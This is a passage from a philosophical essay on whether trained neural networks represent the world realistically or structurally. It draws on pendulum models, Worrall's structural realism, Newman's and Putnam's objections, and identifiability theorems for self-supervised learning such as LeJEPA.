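One realist answer is that theories transfer. An astronomer who has found the force that holds our solar system together can apply the same law to any other. Hooker and Hooker imagine the retort that the relevant input–output relationships would serve any practical purpose just as well. But an astronomer who knows the law of gravitation can start predicting a new system from the masses, positions and velocities of its planets, while a network without the law might first need a long record of that system. The retort assumes unlimited data, so I think the realist's answer is better than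 Hooker and Hooker allow.

Another answer is that theories describe what could happen as well as what does. This matters most at a bifurcation, where a small change in conditions alters the kind of behaviour a system shows. Suppose an engineer mounts a one-metre pendulum on a vertical axle, so that the plane in which it swings turns at a steady rate ω. Leaving out the slight friction that eventually brings the weight to rest, the equation becomes

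θ″ = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/ℓ) sin θ.

Below about 30 turns a minute, the weight settles at the bottom. Above that speed, the bottom is unstable, and the weight settles at an angle whose cosine is g/(ℓω²). At 40 turns a minute, the angle is about 56 degrees. A record of where the weight settled at lower speeds contains no sign of this change.

Hooker and Hooker suggest a different reason why machine learning might fail at bifurcations. Computers round their numbers, and a bifurcation can turn tiny differences into large ones. Hooker and Hooker don't regard this argument as conclusive, and it seems weak, because scientists who start from a theory usually compute with rounded numbers too.

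Hooker and Hooker rest realism on the inherent value of knowing what there is, whether or not it improves prediction. They doubt that a network would provide such knowledge. If Newton had trained a network on the planets, its states might have encoded gravity as numerical relationships that took hundreds of pages to print. A Martian might find those pages easy to use, and it is hard to give an objective reason for calling only Newton's short formula interpretable. If the pages agreed with Newton's law in every possible case, they would be a reformulation of it, less convenient but otherwise no worse.

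### Adequacy for a purpose

Van Fraassen says he leans towards pragmatism but would not be happy to end up there. Pesonen (2026) embraces it in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*. Many philosophers explain mental representation through reference and truth, so that a thought represents cats by referring to cats. Pesonen replaces these notions with inference and adequacy for purpose. On this account, a model represents something if it lets its user draw useful conclusions about that thing, and a good model supports the conclusions its user needs for the task at hand.

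Someone might show where three Lithuanian cities lie by arranging a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug on a table. The pepper mill represents Kaunas during this conversation and probably never again, so it would be silly to ask whether it *really* represents Kaunas. Scientific models are also less tied to their subjects than they seem. Physicists developed the Ising model for magnets, and social scientists now use it to study opinions, but nothing in its equations determines which of the two it describes.

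On this view, the pendulum network that keeps only the energy is inadequate for some purposes but not defective in itself. Models can be ranked only relative to their uses, so no description is privileged. Pesonen adds that even if nature has one privileged system of categories, human thought does not track it.

Pesonen still gives a reason for minds to have models. An agent can learn by trial and error which action pays off in which situation, without a model of how the environment works. If the goal suddenly changes, as when an employee gets a new task in the same office, those habits lead to the wrong actions. Learning new habits is slow and overwrites the old ones. An agent that has learned what its actions lead to can choose different actions immediately.

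The account is harder to apply to networks that don't act. Scientists can stipulate what a model stands for, and in Pesonen's theory an organism's goal-directed activity determines what its mental models stand for. A network trained on a fixed set of photographs neither stipulates what its model stands for nor acts toward goals. We could judge the network by its designers' purpose or its users', but these can differ, so a hospital that adopts it for a new purpose has to assess its adequacy again.

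### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Biologists use the word *Umwelt* for the world as an organism perceives it, which depends on what matters to that organism. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that humans can't see, but it doesn't see red. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the Umwelt of an animal or a network determines its representations. An animal's Umwelt depends on its surroundings, its senses, the movements it can make, its goals and the energy it can spend. A network's Umwelt depends on its architecture, training data and training objective.

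Bosch and colleagues offer their hypothesis as an alternative to universality, the view that all sufficiently capable systems converge on the same representation of reality. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the best-known version of universality. If there is one best representation, differences between systems are errors or signs of unfinished learning. They reply that every system has to compromise between constraints. A human brain, for example, would have to be about ten times larger to process the whole visual field as sharply as the centre. Different constraints make different compromises best, and two systems should resemble each other where their constraints overlap. Bosch and colleagues' hypothesis therefore predicts that some systems will share some representations, and that the differences will be systematic because they follow from differences in what each system needs.

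The most familiar evidence comes from differences between species. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor where humans have three, Bogong moths have visual neurons tuned to the stars, and migrating birds detect the Earth's magnetic field. Patterns of functional connectivity in the brain are also more alike in closely related species than in distant ones. Individual humans differ systematically too. Some are colour-blind, people disagreed about the colours of a dress in a famous photograph, and learning to read or long childhood experience with Pokémon can produce specialised brain regions.

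Many image classifiers rely mainly on texture, whereas humans rely on shape. Better performance doesn't always make a network more similar to the brain, and training on different tasks gives different representations. Bosch and colleagues attribute the strong similarities that other researchers have measured to a human-centred Umwelt that the networks all share. The networks learn from photographs that people took, often with categories that people named, and their architectures draw on human vision. Some networks that predict brain activity well on natural scenes fail on unusual synthetic images. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to train networks under much less human conditions, for example on smells or echoes.

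This is a strong case against the claim that every capable system ends up with the same representation, but a weaker one against realism. The bee and the human see different features of the same flower, and both can be right, so most of the evidence from species concerns coarsenings. By contrast, networks that rely on texture and networks that rely on shape are local rivals, because texture and shape predict the same labels on ordinary photographs but different ones on a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin.

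Some of the evidence also fits the hypothesis badly. Bosch and colleagues cite differences between networks that started from different random weights, but two such networks can have the same architecture, data and objective. By the hypothesis's own criteria they share an Umwelt, so their differences can't be adaptations to different needs. The hypothesis is also quite flexible. When unrelated animals evolve similar photoreceptors, Bosch and colleagues say that the animals' constraints overlap at a deeper level. A realist could say that the shared constraint is the behaviour of light. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, such as those of solid obstacles, and deny only that this shows a general tendency towards one optimal model. They also doubt that scale would remove the differences, and argue that more brain capacity and data would not give a bee human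 representations.

### When conditions change

Can usefulness alone explain why a model keeps working after conditions change? Three models, all developed at 20 turns a minute, predict where the turning pendulum will settle. The first always predicts the bottom. The second adds the small-angle effect of turning to the linear law, which gives θ″ = (ω² − g/ℓ)θ. The third uses the full equation. At 20 turns a minute they are equally useful. At 40, the first is wrong. The second correctly predicts that the weight will leave the bottom, but wrongly predicts that the angle will grow without limit. The full equation gives 56 degrees.

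The difference comes from how accurately each one describes the forces on the weight. Their past usefulness can't explain it, because all three had been equally useful. The linear version is especially good evidence for this, since it succeeds where its description is correct and fails elsewhere.

Pesonen accepts something close to this, conceding that a model could hardly support correct and non-trivial inferences without capturing important aspects of its subject, such as causal structure. So a pragmatist can agree that a model must get something right to succeed under new conditions, and deny only that correctness is what makes a state a representation. Van Fraassen could instead say that the full equation is right about how the weight moves at every speed, which anyone can observe, and that nobody has to believe in an unobservable force as well. I don't see how the pendulum example could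 refute that, but it does refute the simpler view that a model's record of success is the only reason to favour it.

Continued success doesn't show what a model gets right, either. Suppose the skin-lesion network that relied on rulers is used at a second hospital, where doctors also tend to photograph malignant lesions beside a ruler. It will keep working because rulers still go with malignancy in the photographs. Its users may conclude that it has learned something about cancer, and they will discover the mistake when a hospital stops using rulers and the network's accuracy falls.

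### A common ground

Lin argues that realists and instrumentalists can share a theory of evidence because everyone values some truths. An instrumentalist who asks which model predicts best wants the true answer to that question. A constructive empiricist wants to know whether all of a theory's observable consequences are true, and a realist wants to know whether the theory itself is true. For each question, learning theorists can ask whether some method would eventually reach the true answer and stay with it as evidence accumulates. Lin proposes that a justified method must meet the highest standard of this kind achievable for that question.

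The two sides disagree when the usual minimum standard cannot be met. Lin's example is the physicist Jean Perrin's argument for atoms. Einstein's equation for the jitter of pollen grains in water contains Avogadro's number, a measure of how finely matter is divided. Perrin derived an equation for how the density of suspended particles falls with height, and it contains the same number. If atoms exist, experiments based on the two equations must give the same value for it; otherwise the values could be anything, and might agree by coincidence.

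In Lin's simplified model, a world with atoms and an atomless world where the two values happen to agree would produce exactly the same measurements. No method can reach the truth in both, so an anti-realist suspends judgement for as long as the values agree. A realist infers atoms unless the values differ, and is wrong only in the atomless worlds where they agree. If we plot every atomless world by its two values, the worlds where the realist is wrong form a line in a plane, so the realist's method reaches the truth almost everywhere in the geometrical sense. Lin proves that only methods of this kind reach the truth almost everywhere, never abandon a correct answer, and succeed in as many worlds as any method could. The remaining dispute is whether "almost everywhere" is good enough, or whether a justified method has to work in every world that the background assumptions allow.

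An anti-realist can fairly object that "almost everywhere" is a geometric claim, and that a thin line of worlds isn't necessarily improbable. Lin describes the result as a first step that covers one simplified case.

Most disagreements between trained networks are easier to settle than Perrin's. His two worlds contradict each other about atoms but agree on every measurement, so they are neither reformulations of each other nor local rivals. The linear and sine laws of the pendulum agree closely on small swings but differ on wide ones, and even an anti-realist accepts measurements of wide swings as evidence. Realists and instrumentalists should therefore both recommend that a network trained on small swings be tested on wide ones.

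## The structuralist case: only relations are shared with the world

Like realists, structuralists accept a successful theory's account of how things are related, but they suspend judgement on what the things are. John Worrall gave the best-known modern version of this view in 1989, with the theory of light as his main example.

In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel took light to be a vibration of the ether, an elastic solid that supposedly filled all space. When light reaches a sheet of glass, part of it bounces off. For vibrations parallel to the glass, Fresnel calculated the height of the reflected wave as a fraction of the incoming one:

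r = −sin(i − t) / sin(i + t)

Here i is the angle at which the light arrives and t is the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from the perpendicular. For ordinary glass and light arriving at 45 degrees, r is about −0.30, so the surface reflects about 9 per cent of the light's energy. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory gives the same formula, but what vibrates is an electric field. Physicists still use the formula, though they no longer believe in the ether.

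Worrall concluded that Fresnel was right about certain relations and wrong about the things they related. This lets a structuralist do justice to both of the main arguments about realism. Fresnel's success is no miracle, because his equations do describe how light behaves, and Laudan's list of successful but false theories does not count against structuralism, which does not require belief in the ether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) adds a case from chemistry. Chemists who thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals as one kind of process, and smelting as its reverse. Lavoisier's oxygen theory dropped phlogiston but kept that classification.

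Worrall left it unclear whether things have natures that science can't reach. Epistemic structural realists say that they do, or at least might. In 1998 James Ladyman argued for an ontic version of structural realism, which revises the picture of what exists instead of limiting what we can know. On this version, successful theories describe modal relations, which cover what would happen as well as what does. For example, Newton's explanation of why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth survives in current physics, along with what it implies would happen in other circumstances, even though general relativity has replaced his theory of gravity.

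### Relations inside a network

Structuralism suits trained networks because a single unit rarely means anything by itself. Culcu (2025) explains in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* that researchers instead look at the geometry of the whole activation space, where distances, angles and clusters correspond to relations of meaning.

Suppose a network stores a pendulum's angle and velocity, suitably scaled, in two separate units. One state is (3, 0), another is (0, 4), and the distance between them is 5. A second network holds the same information rotated by 45 degrees, so the states become (2.12, 2.12) and (−2.83, 2.83). The distance is still 5. A structuralist can say that the two networks share what matters, the relations between states, and differ only in their coordinates.

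But rotation is only one kind of reformulation. A third network might store velocity at twice the scale, which changes the second state to (0, 8) and the distance to about 8.5. Halving the velocity undoes the change. The three networks therefore don't all share the same distances, but they do share weaker relations, such as which points lie on a straight line and which point is midway between two others. If we also allow reformulations that bend the space, even those relations are lost, so a structuralist has to say which relations count.

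### Which view researchers take for granted

Culcu also tried to classify the unstated assumptions about representation in machine-learning papers under four positions. Structural realists think that structures exist in nature and that science discovers them. Structural idealists think that people construct structures to organise experience and make predictions. Eliminative structuralists think that only structures exist and that things are mere nodes in them. Non-eliminative structuralists think that structures are abstract mathematical objects, and that things exist but are defined by their positions in these structures.

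Culcu classifies a paper by first asking whether it treats neurons and features as things in their own right or only as nodes. If it treats them as things, Culcu then asks whether it describes structure as discovered, with words like "uncover" and "reveal", or as imposed, with words like "construct" and "design". Culcu classifies a paper as idealist if it describes structure as imposed. If it describes structure as discovered, Culcu also asks whether it ties that structure to particular data or treats it as abstract mathematics.

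Culcu searched four databases for work from 2005 to 2025, found 27 candidates and narrowed them to five. Culcu classified three as idealist, one as eliminative, one as non-eliminative and none as realist, and concludes that the field has overwhelmingly adopted an instrumentalist outlook.

Five papers can't support that. Even if Culcu had drawn them at random from a field where 45 per cent of papers were realist, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the five was. The selection instead favoured papers that a single reader could follow without specialist training, and that reader did all the coding. Three of the five are about interpretability or explanation, where authors naturally discuss human purposes. For example, Culcu classifies Zachary Lipton's paper as idealist based on a passage about why people want interpretable models, but someone who thinks networks discover real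 structure could have written the same passage. The sample also leaves out The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is openly realist. The scheme is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a paper than as a survey of the field.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell defended a much stricter structuralism in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He held that we know the qualities of our own experiences but can infer only the structure of the world behind them. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that if we know only the world's structure, we know almost nothing about it.

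Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members of one system always have related partners in the other, and vice versa. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and join the dots of those who are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is nothing like being acquainted.

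Suppose we have four states of a swinging pendulum, a quarter of a period apart, and a network whose activations fall into four clusters, numbered 1 to 4. The table shows two of the ways to pair the states with the clusters.

| State of the pendulum | State a quarter of a period later | Cluster in pairing A | Cluster in pairing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left, at rest | Bottom, moving right | 1 | 1 |
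| Bottom, moving right | Far right, at rest | 2 | 3 |
| Far right, at rest | Bottom, moving left | 3 | 2 |
| Bottom, moving left | Far left, at rest | 4 | 4 |

Under pairing A, the relation "comes next" becomes the list 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→1 on the clusters. Under pairing B, it becomes 1→3, 3→2, 2→4, 4→1. Under either pairing, the clusters have exactly the structure of the swing. Yet we wrote down both lists without looking at what the network does. In the usual mathematical sense, a relation is just such a list, so both lists are relations on the clusters.

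The pendulum's four states can be paired one-to-one with the network's four clusters in 24 ways. Four states form 16 ordered pairs, so there are 65,536 possible relations among them, and each has a counterpart among the clusters under every pairing. The same is true of an untrained network with four clusters, or of four mugs on a shelf. If "the network shares the pendulum's structure" means only that some relation among the clusters matches the one among the pendulum's states, we learn from it only that there are four of each.

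William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman extended the objection in 1985 to theories written as Ramsey sentences. To write a theory this way, we replace each term for something unobservable with "there is some property such that". In an example from Grover Maxwell, who revived Russell's view in the 1960s, "If a radium atom decays, a nearby Geiger counter clicks" becomes "there are two properties such that, if anything has both, a nearby Geiger counter clicks". The new sentence is trivially true, because we can choose a property that nothing has, and then the condition never applies. More generally, if a theory is consistent and right about everything observable, its Ramsey sentence is true as long as there are the right number of things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Demopoulos and Friedman concluded that Russell's realism collapses into a strict empiricism, on which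 all theories with the same observable consequences are equally true.

Russell answered Newman in a letter of April 1928. On the usual reading, he conceded the objection and said he had always assumed more than structure, for instance that our perceptions are continuous in space and time with their causes. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a "not" is missing from the letter as it appears in Russell's autobiography, and that this changes our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge.

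Some structuralists think the objection fails. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that Newman never shows that claims about structure are uninformative. In his view, Russell starts from particular relations among our perceptions and infers that particular relations among their causes have the same structure, so it doesn't matter that many other relations have it too. Researchers who study networks are usually in this position. They compare distances between activations with distances in the world, so they have specified a relation before they look for a match. The reply works, but only because they know which relation they are measuring, and that knowledge isn't purely structural.

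### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument against a strong form of realism in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Given all the true sentences about some collection of objects, we can reassign the names so that each refers to a different object, and reinterpret every predicate to match. Every sentence stays true, so even the complete list of truths doesn't determine what any word refers to.

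The pendulum gives a simple example. The sentence "Far left comes before the bottom, moving right" is true. Suppose we use "far left" to refer to the far right and "the bottom, moving right" to refer to the bottom, moving left, and swap the other two names to match. The sentence is still true, because the mirror image of a swing is also a swing. "Comes before" can keep its meaning here, but we would have to reinterpret it too if we reassigned the names less symmetrically.

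An obvious answer is that "far left" refers to the state that causes us to use the phrase. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence, in which we can reinterpret the word "causes" too. Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* that a causal connection constrains reference whether or not anyone has described it. This seems right for networks. If readings from the far left put a network into cluster 1, they do so whatever we mean by "cause".

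### Limiting which relations count

Newman argued that excluding relations defined only by a list would not help, because it is easy to find another relation that has the same pattern and isn't just a list. He imagined four events called a, α, β and γ, and a list that pairs a with each of the others and contains no other pairs. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between exactly the same pairs, but it is trivial. To exclude trivial relations as well, Newman thought, we would have to treat importance as a basic quality of the things in the world, which he considered absurd.

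David Lewis accepted something close to this. His *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) distinguishes natural properties, which mark real similarities, from the countless others that correspond to arbitrary collections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* illustrates the idea with addition, which is more natural than "quaddition", a rule invented by Saul Kripke. Quaddition gives the same answer as addition when the sum is below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so 30 quus 20 is 50, but 30 quus 40 is 5. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to David Lewis’s Metaphysics* explains that, on Lewis's account, natural properties are also more eligible for our words to refer to, which helps to answer Putnam.

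If only natural relations count, most of the 65,536 are excluded. This reply assumes that some relations in the world are more natural than others, so it reintroduces a privileged description as an assumption, but it doesn't help us find that description. For someone who has seen only small sums, quaddition is a local rival of addition, and calling addition natural doesn't replace checking a larger sum. Ideas about which kinds are natural have also changed with scientific theories, so Laudan's historical argument applies again. It is also unclear whether any relation in the network is natural in Lewis's sense. The distance between two activation vectors is calculated from numbers in a computer's memory and has no special status in physics.

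Newman preferred a narrower repair: admitting that we know directly what it is for two events to be causally next to each other. Researchers can apply this idea by letting the pendulum network run on its own predictions and recording the order in which it visits the clusters. Suppose the order is 1, 2, 3, 4. Pairing B is then wrong, and only four of the 24 pairings remain possible, because the partner chosen for "far left" determines the others. To decide among those four, the researchers show the network readings from a weight at the far left and see which cluster it enters. The mugs on the shelf fail the first test because they don't succeed one another.

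Newman warned that if we make this repair and admit direct knowledge of one relation that isn't purely structural, it is hard to say why we couldn't have more. That is awkward for Russell, but it needn't worry an engineer, who never claimed to know only the structure of a network. The test shows what each cluster stands for but not which coordinates to use, because a network with rotated states would also pass. It also can't distinguish the linear law of the pendulum from the sine law, since both produce the same cycle on small swings. On Ladyman's view, the two laws describe different structures because they predict different motion after a hard push, and only one of those descriptions can be privileged.

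Another reply restricts the pairings instead of the relations, accepting only pairings simple enough for something to use. This doesn't help with four states, because a table with four entries is always simple. With a million states of the pendulum, an arbitrary pairing needs a million entries, whereas rotating or rescaling two numbers needs only four. Researchers face the same choice when they limit the complexity of their probes. But it is hard to say what makes a pairing simple, since the same pairing can be simple in one notation and complicated in another. One possible standard is what the network itself can easily read. Each unit adds up weighted inputs, so a weighted sum of activations is easy for the next layer to read. Other quantities would be easy to read in a network with a different design. The description selected by this standard is therefore privileged only for a particular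 user, and a pragmatist could accept it without becoming a realist.

### When two theories are one

Structuralists say that theories with the same structure agree about the world, so they need a rule for when two theories are the same. Suppose someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. The new book only uses familiar words in an unfamiliar way, though it seems to contradict the old one because it describes molecules as parts of electrons. W. V. Quine, who gave this example in 1975, proposed that two formulations express the same theory if they have the same observable consequences and we can turn one into a logical equivalent of the other by systematically replacing its predicates. Clark Glymour defended a stricter standard, which requires translations in both directions. Translating a statement into the other theory and back must produce a statement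 equivalent to the original.

The there-and-back test distinguishes well between descriptions of the pendulum. Translating the angle and velocity into rotated coordinates and back leaves them unchanged. The energy alone fails the test because the phase can't be recovered from it, and the linear law fails when tested against the sine law.

A purely structural view like Maxwell's can't use such a test to separate theories that agree on all observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane English argued in 1973 that two incompatible Ramsey sentences can't share all their observable consequences. So if a theory is nothing more than its Ramsey sentence, theories with the same observable consequences can never conflict.

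Even with a good test, experts can disagree about a familiar case. Section 1's energy formula for the pendulum, in terms of θ and p, belongs to Hamiltonian mechanics. Lagrangian mechanics uses the angle and its rate of change θ′, and starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

L = ½mℓ²(θ′)² − mgℓ(1 − cos θ).

L grows with θ′ at the rate mℓ²θ′, which is the momentum p. By Lagrange's rule, p changes at the rate at which L grows with θ, so mℓ²θ″ = −mgℓ sin θ, which is Newton's equation again. To return to the Hamiltonian version, we calculate E = pθ′ − L. The translation works in both directions because a pendulum's momentum determines its velocity. In some other systems, momentum doesn't determine velocity, and the translation needs extra rules.

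Most physicists treat Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics as one theory. Jill North argued in 2009 that they are not equivalent, because they use different amounts of structure. Hamiltonian mechanics requires a way to measure areas in the space of positions and momenta. Lagrangian mechanics, she argued, requires a way to measure distances, which also determines areas, so Hamiltonian mechanics has less structure and is closer to the real structure of the world. Erik Curiel agreed in 2014 that the structures differ but concluded that classical systems have exactly the structure Lagrangian mechanics provides. In 2019 Thomas Barrett compared all the models of each theory, together with the maps between those models, and found that whether the theories are equivalent depends on how one states them.

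This dispute is a problem for structuralists, though someone choosing between two networks, one built on each form, could ignore it. North and Curiel both look to structure for what a theory gets right, and both know the equations completely, yet they disagree about which structure a swinging weight has. Before we can say what we learn from the data about a hidden structure, we have to state which differences between descriptions we will ignore.

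## Can data fix the hidden variables?

An identifiability theorem shows that the data determine the hidden variables, except for differences between descriptions that mathematicians have chosen in advance to ignore. Every such theorem requires assumptions about how the data were generated, so its value to a realist depends on whether those assumptions are true and whether anyone could find out.

In the usual setting, N latent variables z = (z₁, …, z_N) produce an observation x = g(z). If a camera films a robot arm, z might hold the joint angles, x the pixels, and g the process that turns the angles into pixels. Nobody observes z or knows g. A network f turns each observation back into N numbers, so the combined map h(z) = f(g(z)) takes the true latents to the network's outputs. If h(z) = z, the network has recovered the latents exactly. Theorists ask which other maps h remain possible once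 the network has fitted the data as well as it can.

### Different latents, same data

Suppose there are two latents, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each independent of the other. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, so it looks the same from every direction. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

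The new variables are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Since z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2, u can produce any picture that z produces through g, using a function that converts u to z and then applies g. The two accounts give exactly the same distribution of pictures, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.

A similar trick works for any continuous distribution, not just the Gaussian, as Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) describe in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* An invertible function first turns the latents into independent standard Gaussians. A rotation then mixes these without changing their distribution, and the inverse of the first function is applied to the result. The resulting variables have the same distribution as the original latents but can mix them in a complicated way.

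For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the state (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the Gaussian scale. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting back to the uniform scale gives (0.82, 0.82). The same steps take (0.9, 0.9) to about (0.50, 0.97). The new variables are still independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the old ones, and the map between them is nonlinear.

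Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published the original negative results in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999). Francesco Locatello and colleagues studied the problem in modern networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), where "disentangled" means each unit represents one latent variable.

The old and new variables are equivalent descriptions of the pictures. They conflict only when someone adds a claim about individual variables, such as that a motor can change the first without changing the second. Changing the first variable while holding the second fixed moves the robot arm differently in the old description than in the new one.

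### What a second look adds

The construction above preserves the distribution of single pictures. It need not preserve the way one picture follows another, and Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, take advantage of this. LeJEPA is a method for training networks without labels. It shows the network two related views, such as nearby frames of a video, and rewards it for giving them similar outputs, without asking it to predict any pixels. A network could cheat by giving every picture the same output, so LeJEPA also pushes the outputs towards a Gaussian distribution with independent components of variance 1. In the idealised version, the network minimises

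L(h) = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) being standard Gaussian,

where z and z′ are the latents behind the two views and E is the average over all pairs.

Klindt and colleagues make three assumptions about the world. The latents are independent, and the next value of each depends only on its own present value. The process is stationary, so both views have the same distribution. Finally, the noise is additive: z′ᵢ = mᵢ(zᵢ) + ηᵢ, where mᵢ is a fixed function and the random part ηᵢ doesn't depend on zᵢ. Their main result also requires Gaussian latents that all fade towards the average at the same rate:

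z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η.

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a latent's values in consecutive views, and η is fresh standard Gaussian noise.

Because the outputs have a fixed variance, making them similar across views is the same as making them highly correlated. A linear feature such as z₁ has a correlation of ρ across views. For a quadratic feature, squaring the equation above and averaging over the noise gives ρ²z₁² + 1 − ρ², so z₁² − 1 becomes ρ²(z₁² − 1) on average, and its correlation is ρ². The product z₁z₂ also has a correlation of ρ², since each factor contributes one ρ.

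The same pattern continues for cubes and higher powers. Any finite-variance function of Gaussian variables splits into uncorrelated linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts, called Hermite components. The part of degree d keeps a correlation of ρᵈ. With ρ = 0.9, linear features keep 0.9, quadratic ones 0.81 and cubic ones about 0.73. An output with 80 per cent of its variance in the linear part and 20 per cent in the quadratic part keeps 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. Dropping the quadratic part would raise this to 0.9, and removing any other nonlinear distortion would also raise the correlation.

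### Four theorems

Klindt and colleagues prove four theorems, and checked the proofs with the Lean proof assistant, taking some standard background results as axioms.

The recovery theorem establishes a minimum of 2(1 − ρ)N for L(h) in this Gaussian world. L(h) reaches this minimum exactly when h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. With two latents and ρ = 0.9, the minimum is 0.4. Any network that reaches it has recovered the latents up to Q, and its outputs follow the same law of change as the latents. The theorem applies to any network that can compute such an h, which is impossible if g maps two different states to the same picture, as when one object hides another.

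The uniqueness theorem is the converse. If the three assumptions hold and every optimal h with uncorrelated, unit-variance outputs is linear, the latents must be Gaussian. The proof uses the feature of a single latent that changes most slowly. For processes with constant noise, this feature always rises or always falls with the latent, but it is linear only if the slope of log p is linear, where p is the latent's density, and this is true only of a Gaussian. With other distributions, a network might recover the order of a latent's values but stretch some parts of the scale. In the classical theory for linear g, by contrast, the latents can be separated unless they are Gaussian.

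Gaussian latents are not sufficient for the guarantee, according to the paper's appendix, although the abstract suggests they are both necessary and sufficient. For example, a latent z could change sign at each step if it lies between −1 and 1, and then fade and pick up noise as before. It would satisfy the three assumptions and keep its Gaussian distribution. With ρ = 0.9, however, z would keep a correlation of only about 0.54, while z² − 1 would still keep 0.81. Alignment would therefore favour z² − 1 over z, even though z² − 1 can't distinguish positive values from negative ones. Klindt and colleagues answer that no continuous process with constant noise jumps like this over a short interval. That seems right, and it means the guarantee needs an assumption about motion as well as distribution.

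The error bound covers networks that only come close to the optimum. Let δ be the excess of the loss over the best value for outputs with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the outputs are from being uncorrelated with variance 1. Then some rotation Q satisfies

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

If ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, the denominator is 0.18, so D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. With two latents, whose total variance is 2, the average squared error is therefore at most 5.5 per cent of the variance. The same δ gives a much weaker guarantee when the two views are nearly identical. At ρ = 0.99, the bound rises to about 1.74, or 87 per cent of the variance.

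The planning theorem concerns planning with the recovered state. Suppose a robot tries to minimize the squared distance between its final state and a goal. Rotating both leaves the distance unchanged, so the best plan in the learned coordinates uses the same actions and ends at the same distance from the goal as the best plan in the true ones. The same holds for any objective that rotations don't affect. A penalty for moving one particular joint is affected, so someone would have to translate it into the learned coordinates first. The theorem also assumes that the robot knows how its actions change the state, which it still has to learn.

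### Experiments inside and outside the assumptions

In simulations that match the Gaussian world, the method works very well. One test rotated each point around the origin by an angle that grew with its distance from the origin, producing a spiral. This leaves a Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the observations already had LeJEPA's target distribution. The network could learn to undo the spiral only by comparing views, and it did so up to a rotation.

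Klindt and colleagues then scaled up from 2 latents to 4,096. A linear readout from the trained network's outputs explained more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in the latents for up to 2,048 latents, compared with roughly three quarters for a linear readout from the raw observations. At 4,096 latents, the figure for the trained network fell to 66 per cent, but larger training batches restored it. The networks' architecture mirrored the function g, so the test shows that training can find the optimum when the network's design already suits the problem.

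Klindt and colleagues tested what happens when the assumptions fail by varying the latents' distribution from heavy-tailed to nearly uniform. Recovery was best at the Gaussian, as the uniqueness theorem predicts. They also trained networks on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process, a linear readout explained 95 per cent of the variance at ρ = 0.99. When the images came from an arm carrying out a task, the results were much worse and depended on how far apart the two frames were. With adjacent frames, the readout explained 71 per cent of the variance in one angle and none in the other. At the best spacing, eight frames, it explained about 80 per cent in both. The arm and camera were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the arm moved.

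The task data violated several assumptions at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the non-Gaussian angles. Unequal rates of change can do damage on their own. If a slow latent has ρ = 0.99 and a fast one has ρ = 0.95, the square of the slow latent has ρ of about 0.98, which is still higher than the fast latent's. A network with two outputs therefore does better to represent the slow latent and its square, and leave out the fast latent. Klindt and colleagues saw this happen in a separate test. Avoiding it requires the fastest latent to change less than twice as fast as the slowest, with the rate measured as −log ρ.

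The frictionless pendulum would be an even worse case. Its next angle depends on its present velocity, so angle and velocity don't evolve independently. Suppose the training data contain many small swings of different sizes, each view shows enough frames to reveal the velocity, and the views lie a tenth of a period apart. The angle then has a correlation of about 0.81 between views, while the energy has a correlation of 1 because it never changes. Training that rewards stability would favour the energy and discard the phase. The same objective that recovers every latent in the Gaussian world would therefore produce a coarsening here.

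A user also has to choose the number of outputs without knowing N, the true number of latents. When there were eight latents, networks with fewer outputs kept some nearly intact and lost the rest. Adding outputs beyond eight did not improve recovery, and the spread of the outputs revealed the true number of latents.

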